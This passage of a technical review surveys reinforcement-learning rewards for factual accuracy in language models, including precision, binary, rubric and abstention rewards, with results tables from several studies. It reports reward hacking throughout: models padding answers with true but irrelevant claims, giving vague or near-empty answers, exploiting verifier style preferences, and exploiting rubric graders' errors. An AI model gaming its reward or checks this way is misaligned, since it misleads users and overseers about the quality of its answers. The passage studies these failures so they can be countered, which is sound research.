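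$$R(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if } y \text{ is malformed,}\\[4pt] \dfrac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[y_{\text{ans}}\succ y_{\text{ref}}] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the number of claims in the final answer and $F$ is the number that the search results support. The first term measures precision. The 1 added to its denominator avoids division by zero and also slightly favours longer answers, since one supported claim scores 0.5 while ten score 0.91. The second term rewards detail. The third adds $\mu$ if a language model judges the final answer $y_{\text{ans}}$ to be better than the reference model's answer $y_{\text{ref}}$. An answer is malformed if it does not separate the reasoning from the final answer in the required format.

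The extra terms were responses to reward hacking. Precision alone can favour short answers, since one fact is easier to get right than fifty. But a bonus for supported claims encourages padding. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying he was an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article and still score highly on precision and detail.

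Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested the reward terms by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with different weights on each term. In the table, precision is the share of claims that were supported, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. All figures are averages over the six question sets.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
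|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Adding the detail bonus to the precision reward raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated the answers worse. The model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question, which improved both measures. The relevance term countered this with little loss of precision. The main model left out the detail bonus ($\lambda = 0$) and still gained 23.1 points in precision and 23% in supported claims. DPO with pairs chosen by the same checker reached almost the same precision,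 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%.

No human checked these results. The researchers used different models for training and testing, so the policy is less likely to have learned only the quirks of one verifier. But both stages used the VeriScore method, so both have its weaknesses.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also combines factuality with other aims. It prepares a factual checklist for each question before training and adds a preference model's score for general quality, a format reward and a penalty for excessive length.

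### One point for an answer without contradictions

Chen, Asai and colleagues argued that partial credit caused much reward hacking, so their method gives no reward to an answer with even one contradiction. Because their checker doesn't extract separate claims, it processes answers two to four times as fast as a VeriScore reward.

They saved more time by collecting the documents before training. They took factual questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI models, and used the answer already in the dataset as a Google query. They stored up to ten web pages per question and dropped questions with fewer than three. During training, a keyword search picks the eight most relevant passages from these pages, each up to 512 tokens long. Qwen3-32B, a larger model than the ones in training, then receives the question, the answer being checked and the passages. It is instructed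 to look only for contradictions and not to count omissions or statements the passages don't support as errors.

The table below shows the training results for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The first four columns give hallucination rates. For long answers, the rate is the share of claims that the retrieved evidence does not support, and for short answers it is the share of questions answered wrongly. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's responses when given general requests, after adjusting for length.

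| Training | Biographies | WildHallucinations | Average, long answers | Average, short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 47.6% | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| DPO with VeriScore | 66.9% | 39.8% | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0% |
| Reward from a general quality judge | 80.4% | 50.3% | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| Continuous VeriScore reward | 51.7% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
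| Binary reward | 45.8% | 29.2% | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Chen, Asai and colleagues give two starting points for long answers. One is 76.2%, for biographies alone. The other is 61.9%, the average of biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about people, places and other real things, many of them obscure. The headline reduction of 39.3% is the relative fall in this average, from 61.9% to 37.5%.

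These gains are unlikely to come only from a lenient checker, because the test counted undocumented claims as errors even though the training reward did not. Using the general quality judge as the reward instead made long answers less factual. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

On short questions, wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%, largely because the model learned to abstain. It said "I don't know" to 55% of the questions in PopQA, a set about people and things of varying fame, and to 28% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level science test. It also gave somewhat fewer correct answers.

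The AlpacaEval score fell by 0.8 percentage points with the binary reward and 12.5 with the continuous one, which are drops of 1.4% and 22.8% relative to the starting score. The score fell further with the continuous reward even though that run stopped after about 1,000 steps, half the usual number.

The continuous reward in this comparison had only the VeriScore term. It lacked the relevance judgement that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to prevent harm to general quality, which raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% in their own experiment. The comparison therefore doesn't show that every continuous reward harms general quality. A fair test would compare the binary reward with a continuous reward that combines precision and relevance.

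### How well all-or-nothing scoring resists hacking

A binary reward does block padding. Suppose the search results support five of an answer's ten claims and contradict the other five. The answer scores 0.45 under the precision term $F/(T+1)$, and adding 20 true but irrelevant claims raises that to 0.81. The binary reward is 0 in both cases if the checker catches at least one contradiction.

But an answer can also avoid contradictions by being vague or nearly empty. The binary reward doesn't discourage this, so the KL penalty has to. In one experiment with a penalty weight of 0.001, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. The main run on the 8-billion-parameter model kept its AlpacaEval score with a weight of 0.001, so the safe value probably depends on the model and on when training stops. Chen, Asai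 and colleagues describe the binary reward as inherently resistant to hacking, which is true for padding but not for empty answers.

Their other experiments suggest that turning a score into 0 or 1 is not enough. Answer quality still fell when they gave 1 to answers with a VeriScore above 0.5 and 0 to the rest. When they rewarded the share of claims that no document contradicted, the model wrote true but less relevant statements. When the verifier rated the whole answer from 0 to 10, the model exploited the verifier's preference for certain styles. Only a yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer avoided these problems.

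A binary verdict also gives the model less to learn from. The researchers sampled eight answers per question, and if all eight contain an error, the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, even if one has a single wrong date and another is mostly invented. Many questions produced such ties or near-ties, so the team did not use the binary reward to build DPO pairs.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) later found little difference between the two rewards. In *Only Say What You Know*, they trained several models with each and measured VeriScore's $F_1@K$ on five sets of questions. Qwen3-8B scored 65.6 before training, 65.2 after training with the continuous reward and 65.8 with the binary one. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to about 68 with either. The results for Qwen3-8B look much weaker than those of Chen, Asai and colleagues, but $F_1@K$ partly depends on how many supported claims an answer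 makes. A model that cuts errors by making fewer claims can therefore lower its hallucination rate without raising this score.

### Errors in the fact-checker

A checker often finds no evidence either way. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims from model answers with Google search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims and contradicted only 2.8%. The rest were undecided, nearly always because the results did not cover some part of the claim. The two rewards treat these undecided claims in opposite ways.

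| Search results | Share of claims | Continuous VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the claim | 55% | Counts as correct | No penalty |
| Contradict the claim | 2.8% | Counts as an error | Whole answer scores 0 |
| Leave it undecided | 42% | Counts as an error | Usually no penalty |

About 94% of the claims that VeriScore would count as errors in this sample were therefore undecided rather than contradicted. Some may have been inventions, and others true statements that a few search snippets could not confirm. A continuous reward discourages both kinds of claim, which a binary reward tolerates. If a model invents a prize for a little-known lawyer, no web page is likely to say that the lawyer never won it. The binary reward's verifier reads longer passages, so the shares would differ, but the problem would remain.

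Storing documents in advance can widen this gap. Chen, Asai and colleagues found their pages by searching with an existing answer to the question, so the pages are likely to cover the topics in that answer. If the policy's answer covers something else, the stored pages may contain nothing that contradicts it. The researchers accepted this risk because they expected the pages would be enough to catch most errors.

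Even with the right documents, the verifier can reach the wrong verdict. Song and colleagues trained an open verifier that reached an F1 score of 0.84 against human labels, where 1 is perfect. People also disagreed. In a sample of 50 claims, all three annotators gave the same label to 82%.

A checker can estimate a model's average score accurately while misjudging many individual facts. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT judged individual facts better than a smaller Llama-based checker did, but most of its errors were in accepting unsupported facts, so it overestimated the average score. The smaller checker wrongly accepted some facts and wrongly rejected others, and these errors largely cancelled out. Such a checker is good enough for ranking models by their average score, but in training each wrong verdict still affects an update.

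Some claims are hard to check with any list of search results. One answer said that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation separately, but not that one strengthened the other. Another answer claimed that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results did not mention the two together, and a longer search by Song and colleagues found no evidence for or against the claim.

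The claims that passed tended to resemble encyclopedia sentences. A reward based on supported claims could therefore discourage even sound explanations of causes and significance. Consistent with this, Chen, Asai and colleagues observed that their VeriScore-trained model tended towards general, obviously true statements.

### Scoring parts of an answer

Several methods give feedback on parts of an answer instead of one score for the whole. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence as factual or not, then trains only on the correct sentences in the preferred answer and the incorrect ones in the rejected answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) checks each step of a model's reasoning and adds the average factuality score to the reward for a correct final answer.

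Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FARCA*, go down to individual tokens and also estimate how far to trust each verdict. GPT-4o splits the model's reasoning into claims and marks the words that express each one. A verifier compares each claim with supplied Wikipedia passages and gives a score $r$ from −1, for a contradiction, to +1, for full support. The system then removes the passage sentence most similar to the claim and runs the verifier again. If the score barely changes, the verdict probably did not rest on the relevant evidence. The size of the change, $\Delta$, sets a reliability weight:

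$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right),$$

where 0.16 is the median change in a sample of the training data. If the whole response has advantage $A$, the tokens that express the claim receive

$$\bar A = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|.$$

Suppose a response reaches the right answer and has an advantage of 1, but the verifier gives one of its claims a score of −0.8. If removing the key sentence changes that score by 0.76, then $w$ is 0.95 and the claim's tokens get an advantage of −0.71. Training then makes the false claim less likely while still reinforcing the rest of the response. If the score changes by only 0.06, the verdict is doubtful, so $w$ is 0.38 and the claim's tokens are still reinforced, but with a smaller advantage of 0.32.

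Xie and colleagues compared this measure with human judgements for three verifiers. All three were more accurate on claims where removing the key evidence changed the score more. The measure also reduces the effect of missing documents, since removing an irrelevant sentence should change the score little. But it cannot show whether a claim that no document covers is true.

The gains were modest. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the average score on four hallucination tests was 17.9 before training. GRPO with rewards only for format and correct final answers raised it to 23.2, and FARCA raised it to 25.4. Giving all claims in a sentence the same advantage, or trusting every verdict fully, each lowered FARCA's score by about one point. Training on mathematics alone lowered the model's original score to 9.7, which supports the suspicion that reasoning training can harm factuality. FARCA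 checks claims in the reasoning rather than in the final answer, and the tests used mostly short answers, so these results don't show how well it would work for a long biography.

Luo and colleagues use claim checks to teach a model which parts of its reasoning to trust. They label each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable according to the share of its claims that VeriScore supports. GPT-5 then revises the final answer to remove or soften anything that depends on unreliable steps. The model learns to write both the labels and the revised answer through supervised fine-tuning. This raised Qwen3-8B's $F_1@K$ from 65.6 to 69.1 and Llama-3.1-8B's from 61.5 to 71.8, more than either reinforcement learning reward had achieved. But VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so some of the improvement may come from learning which kinds of claims VeriScore can confirm.

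## Why fact-checked models say less, and rewards for completeness

A fact-checker scores only the claims that an answer makes, so unsupported claims lower the reward but omissions don't. Suppose a user asks for a short biography of Cyril Ramaphosa. Answer A makes ten claims, nine of them supported, while answer B makes only three, all supported. Most readers would learn more from A, but its precision is 0.90 and B's is 1.00. A bonus for detail may not change the order. If the reward adds 0.1 × ln(1 + supported claims) to precision, B still scores higher, with 1.139 to A's 1.130.

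Adding a claim raises an answer's expected precision only if the claim is more likely to pass than the answer's average claim. A model whose claims are right 90% of the time therefore lowers its expected reward by adding one that is 80% likely to be true. All-or-nothing rewards discourage extra claims more strongly, because one failed claim loses the whole reward. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with three claims earns the reward 86% of the time and an answer with ten claims earns it 60% of the time.

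The reward that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used adds 1 to its denominator, which reverses the ranking, so A scores 1.048 and B scores 0.889. This may help explain why their model made more supported claims even when they trained it on precision alone. The added 1 matters less as answers get longer. Without the bonus, an answer with 15 correct claims out of 15 scores 0.94, and one with 45 out of 50 scores 0.88.

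### What two models left out

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with GRPO on both short and long answers. The short questions were quiz questions from TriviaQA and mathematics problems, a quarter of which had no solution. For long answers from a document, they selected 2,000 long web texts and had a language model write a question about each. For long answers from memory, they took quiz questions that MiMo had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, and had a model turn them into open questions. For example, "Who won the 2008 men's final at Wimbledon?" might become a request to introduce Rafael Nadal and explain his nickname. Only the judge was given search results for these questions.

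A long answer scored 1 if the judge found support for every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for formatting faults and up to 0.2 for low information density. A bare but correct answer could score 0.8, but a rich answer with one unsupported claim scored 0. Extra detail raised the expected reward only if it lowered the chance of a fully supported answer by less than 20 percentage points. The team also removed the KL penalty, which might have kept answers closer to their original length.

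The table shows the models before and after training. The last column is the number of claims per answer multiplied by the share the judge found correct.

| Model and test | Fully supported answers | Claims per answer | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, supplied documents | 47% → 79% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38% → 73% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 5% → 44% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
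| MiMo-7B, supplied documents | 35% → 79% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 32% → 52% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 1% → 10% | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 |

On the supplied documents and on LongFact, a set of open questions about many topics, both models dropped correct claims along with errors. Results on biographies were mixed. The figures for fully supported answers make the trained models look better than they are, because a refusal with no claims counts as fully supported. Qwen3-4B learned to refuse about 30% of the biography questions.

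Wang and colleagues compared three ways of keeping answers informative. With the first, the density penalty, answers still became shorter. The second gave a point when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. This barely raised the number of claims, perhaps because the original answers contained so many hallucinations that the judge preferred the shorter ones anyway. The third rewarded the ratio of claims in the new answer to claims in the original. It made answers longer, but gave the lowest accuracy of the three on all the long-answer tests.

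The team also tried checking the model's written reasoning. Checking every claim in the reasoning improved answers about supplied documents but made LongFact answers worse, and it required much more computation. The judge may have marked tentative steps as errors even when the model corrected them later. Having the model summarise its reasoning and checking only the summary gave more balanced results, so the team used this version, shown in the table. It did not consistently do better than ignoring the reasoning.

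### Checklists of what to cover

Counting claims gives Ramaphosa's birthplace as much credit as his presidency. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues instead used a rubric for each question. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a rubric from the question and, if there was one, a reference document. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, merged the two rubrics, removed duplicates and kept at most 25 points. A point was required if either rubric had marked it as required, and optional otherwise.

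If an answer covers $r_c$ of $r_t$ required points and $o_c$ of $o_t$ optional ones, its coverage is

$$C=\begin{cases}0.8\,\dfrac{r_c}{r_t} & \text{if } r_c<r_t,\\[6pt] 0.8+0.2\,\dfrac{o_c}{o_t} & \text{if } r_c=r_t,\end{cases}$$

or simply 0.8 if the answer covers every required point and the rubric has no optional ones. With five required and four optional points, an answer that misses one required point scores 0.64 even if it covers everything else. An answer with all five required points and two optional ones scores 0.9.

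The team trained Qwen3-4B with five rewards on the same 4,000 prompts, half with documents and half from WildChat. In the formulas below, $G$ is 1 if the judge finds no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the number of supported sentences, and $W$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The proxy reward adapts the one by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. The first three result columns are averages over four tests of long answers. The last column is the share of creative-writing prompts on which GPT-4.1 preferred the model's text to a fixed comparison model's.

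| Reward | Formula | Fully grounded | Coverage | Factual sentences | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.208 |
| Grounding only | $G$ | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.108 |
| Grounding and proxies | $G+0.1\log(1+F)+0.1W$ | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.206 |
| Rubric only | $C$ | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.376 |
| Grounding and rubric | $0.5G+0.5C$ | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.180 |
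| Soft mix | $0.5G+0.4C+0.1W$ | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.292 |

The grounding-only reward nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers but reduced coverage. The rubric-only reward raised coverage and more than doubled the number of factual sentences, but fewer than one answer in ten remained fully grounded. The soft mix improved both grounding and coverage over the starting model. Its gain in grounding was modest, perhaps because under its formula the first unsupported sentence lowers the reward by 0.5 and any others have no further effect, while each new rubric point still raises it.

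The grounding-only reward also halved the creative-writing win rate, though stories need no factual support. Training a model to say little about facts apparently made its writing worse in general. The rubric-only model won most often, but it also wrote much longer factual answers, and the judge may have preferred longer stories. On CL-bench, which grades answers against task-specific checklists, success fell from 0.126 to 0.090 with the grounding-only reward, but rose to 0.136 with the soft mix and 0.159 with the rubric alone.

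Most of the drop in coverage from 0.459 to 0.334 came from one test, in which the model wrote biographies without documents. Coverage on that test fell from about 0.39 to 0.04. But it also fell to 0.05 with the rubric-only reward, which measures only coverage, so the grounding reward is unlikely to be the main cause. Average coverage on the other tests fell only from 0.48 to 0.43. Most of that drop came from questions with supplied documents, where coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.43.

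The team repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had been trained to imitate DeepSeek's R1. In early grounding-only runs, its answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so the team added a penalty for very short ones. Even with this penalty, the grounding-only and proxy rewards both cut coverage from 0.364 to about 0.2, while raising the share of fully grounded answers from 0.206 to about 0.50. The equal mix of grounding and rubric rewards reached the same level of grounding and raised coverage to 0.457, but the model's creative-writing win rate fell from 0.046 to 0.028. The soft mix raised that rate slightly, to 0.058, and also beat the starting model on grounding and coverage. The size of the soft mix's grounding gain is uncertain because the paper's main table gives a score of 0.382, while its separate test results average about 0.45.

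### Whether correct claims have to go

These losses seem to conflict with the binary-reward experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 30.0 claims per biography to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all of the reduction was in claims the evidence did not support.

The binary reward usually doesn't penalise claims that no document confirms or contradicts. The grounding rewards in both studies by Wang and colleagues do penalise them, which encourages the model to leave out true but obscure facts. But the binary reward still led to very short answers when the KL penalty was weaker, so leaving such claims unpenalised doesn't by itself remove the incentive to say less.

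Wang and colleagues' 2025 experiments differed from those of Chen, Asai and colleagues in other ways that could matter as much: they used no KL penalty, and many of their prompts came with long documents.

The tests also differ in what share of a model's claims were true before training. In the Qwen3 biographies, only about 29% were, so the model could cut more than half of its claims and keep nearly all the true ones. On LongFact, about 90% of Qwen3-4B's claims were already true, so almost any cut removed a true claim. The biographies in the two projects are more alike. On those, Qwen3-4B gained correct claims in the version shown above, but the number fell from 4.8 to 2.7 per answer when the judge ignored its reasoning.

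*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* adds evidence that the effect on recall depends on the benchmark. The paper describes a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with the average truthfulness of its claims as the only factual reward. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On LongFact, recall rose slightly, from 0.614 to 0.633.

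The experiments show that a factuality reward can remove mainly false claims, but can also remove many true ones. They do not show how much of this difference comes from penalising unconfirmed claims. Testing that would require changing only this rule, keeping the model, prompts and KL penalty the same, and measuring coverage. Counting correct claims would not be enough, because the count can stay the same even when an answer omits the claim the user needed.

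A checklist can recover lost information, but it may also include facts that the model doesn't know. Lin and colleagues found that training a model to state such facts encourages it to invent claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* therefore builds its checklists from the base model's knowledge. It samples eight answers to each question, extracts the claims and keeps those that Wikipedia supports. Combining this checklist with the truthfulness reward brought LongWiki recall back to 0.681, with a precision of 0.552. The checklist alone gave similar recall, but precision fell to 0.424.

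### Padding an answer to satisfy the rubric

Rubric rewards have the opposite weakness, since a model can earn points by adding material. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions. Three frontier models judging the medical answers preferred the trained model's for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's for 78.4% when they didn't. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

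About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be false or long-winded. The result above came from a run with an accurate grader. With a weaker grader, the model also learned to exploit grading errors. On medical questions, three frontier judges checked the criteria that the weaker grader had newly marked as satisfied. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Graders often credited a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

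Shortening the answers may not be enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that cutting rubric-trained answers by 42% did not make them more appropriate to the question. Grouping criteria so that an answer earned credit only if it satisfied a whole group recovered about a third of the loss. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that a fixed template is less likely to score well every time.

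Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, reward precision and coverage together. They define precision $P$ as the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary for meeting the rubric, and $R$ as the weighted share of rubric points that the answer covers. The reward is

$$F_\beta=\frac{(1+\beta^2)PR}{\beta^2P+R}.$$

At $\beta=1$ this is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either number is low. Suppose one answer has perfect precision but covers only 30% of the rubric, while another scores 60% on both. A plain average ranks the first answer higher, by 0.65 to 0.60, but the harmonic mean ranks the second higher, by 0.60 to 0.46.

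Training on medical questions showed the same difference. A coverage-only reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's coverage from 22.6% to 35.7%, but precision fell from 46.6% to 25.5% and answers became nearly four times as long. GPT-5.4 rated them better than the original model's answers only 3.1% of the time. Rewarding the harmonic mean of precision and coverage raised coverage to 32.5% and precision to 53.2%, and GPT-5.4 rated the new answers better 68.0% of the time. Rewarding the plain average gave slightly higher precision but raised coverage only to 26.2%. A language model scored correctness during training, so the method still depends on how well that model detects false statements.

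Benchmarks have begun to count omissions too. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAMUT, a benchmark of questions about everyday photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. Each answer is graded against a checklist. A missing item earns nothing, while a contradicted item subtracts two from the numerator and counts as two in the denominator. If the checklist for Ramaphosa's biography had ten equally important items, answer A, with nine right and one contradicted, would score (9 − 2)/(9 + 2) = 0.64. Answer B, with three right and seven missing, would score 0.30. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%.

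## Rewards for admitting ignorance

A long answer can leave out its doubtful parts, but a short factual question usually gives a model only two choices, to answer or to abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $w$ points. If the model's answer has probability $p$ of being right, answering earns $p - w(1-p)$ points on average. That is more than zero, and so better than abstaining, when

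$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}.$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $w$ points, and abstaining earns 0. A reward-maximising model then answers when its probability of being right is above $w/(1+w)$, which is 50% for $w = 1$, 75% for $w = 3$ and 90% for $w = 9$. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 times, has a higher expected reward than abstaining. If abstaining earns $a$ points instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(a+w)/(1+w)$.

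### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Kalai and colleagues begin their explanation with pretraining. A model that wrote only valid statements could be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones, so writing them is at least as hard as classifying them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot classify ones that hardly appear in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in their training text. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would model the text poorly.

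Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers compare models on benchmarks that discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only partial credit. A model that always admitted uncertainty would therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that guessed.

They propose adding a confidence target $t$ to the instructions of existing benchmarks. The model should answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and it loses $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. This penalty is the value of $w$ that makes $t$ the threshold for answering. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% target, but its formula gives 3.) If the instructions don't state the penalty, a model that abstains often scores better than one that rarely abstains when the penalty is heavy, and worse when it is light. If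 they do state it, one model can adapt to every target and do best at all of them.

The arithmetic of guessing is simple, but the claim that leaderboards perpetuate hallucination is about how developers behave, and the paper does not test it. Developers can train with a different score from the one a benchmark uses. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework ignores how severe errors are, so a biography with one wrong date counts the same as an invented biography. Their pretraining argument builds on a 2024 theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. That theory is limited, according to *Innovation* (2026), because it defines a fact as anything the source documents could contain and so has no separate notion of truth.

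### What reasoning training did to abstention

Developers often train reasoning models by giving 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, which should teach the models to guess. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested this by training four small models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

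The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by, for example, deleting a necessary number. Only "I don't know" earned the point on these problems. The first three rows of the table show how often each model declined unanswerable questions, and the last two show its accuracy on ordinary maths.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
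|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 8% | 85% | 0% | 79% |
| Altered competition problems | 2% | 90% | 0% | 75% |
| Factual questions | 9% | 99% | 1% | 70% |
| Grade-school maths | 90% | 85% | 83% | 79% |
| AMC 2023 competition | 57% | 50% | 15% | 12% |

The improvement carried over to factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although the unanswerable training problems were all mathematical. But this reward teaches a model to spot faulty questions, which is different from admitting ignorance. On an answerable problem, abstaining still earns 0, the same as a wrong guess, so a model that merely lacks the answer does better to guess. All the answerable tests were in mathematics, so the results don't show whether the models also began to decline factual questions they could have answered. A higher share of unanswerable problems lowered some models' accuracy on answerable ones.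 At 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell from about 55% to 45%.

*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared existing models with and without reasoning training on three hallucination tests. DeepSeek's R1 did worse than V3 on all three. It gave truthful answers to 45% of TruthfulQA questions, compared with 53% for V3. On HaluEval, where a model has to pick the factual one of two answers, R1 scored 52% and V3 scored 71%. The smaller reasoning models did much worse. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's written reasoning scored 12% on HaluEval, compared with 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

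Those smaller models are weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because they only imitated R1's output. Choosing at random between two answers would score about 50%, so a score of 12% suggests some other failure, perhaps replies in the wrong format. OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, so reasoning training does not have to increase hallucination. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

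Li and Ng blame three features of all-or-nothing rewards. When correct answers are rare, most samples give no signal and the occasional success causes a large update. The policy also has to keep trying varied outputs to find correct ones, which raises the risk of false statements. Finally, a policy that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero, so it gets no signal to change. These arguments explain why a model may fail to learn the right answer better than they explain why it stops admitting ignorance, which follows directly from a threshold of zero.

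Their remedy, FSPO, checks each sentence of the reasoning against supplied Wikipedia text. It reverses the sign of the advantage for contradicted sentences in successful responses and for supported sentences in failed ones. Training on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 maths problems raised the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's HaluEval score from 48% to 83% and its accuracy on grade-school maths from 65% to 90%.

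### A penalty for wrong answers

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the simplest reward with a penalty: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. It compared this with a two-valued reward that gave −1 for both errors and abstentions. The four answers to the question about Zuma in the earlier GRPO example illustrate the difference.

| Sampled answer | Two-valued reward | Advantage | Three-valued reward | Advantage |
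|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramaphosa | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| Friendly yes | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Longer friendly yes | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |

With the three-valued reward, GRPO makes abstaining more likely whenever a group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. This is the 50% threshold for $w = 1$, with accuracy estimated from the sampled answers.

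Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages over all four sets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which received retrieved documents with each question.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| Supervised, on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% | −17.8 |
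| Two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

The two-valued reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. Switching to the three-valued reward cut wrong answers by 28.9 percentage points and correct answers by 7.8, so about one in five of the added abstentions replaced a correct answer. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the two-valued reward answered nearly all of them incorrectly.

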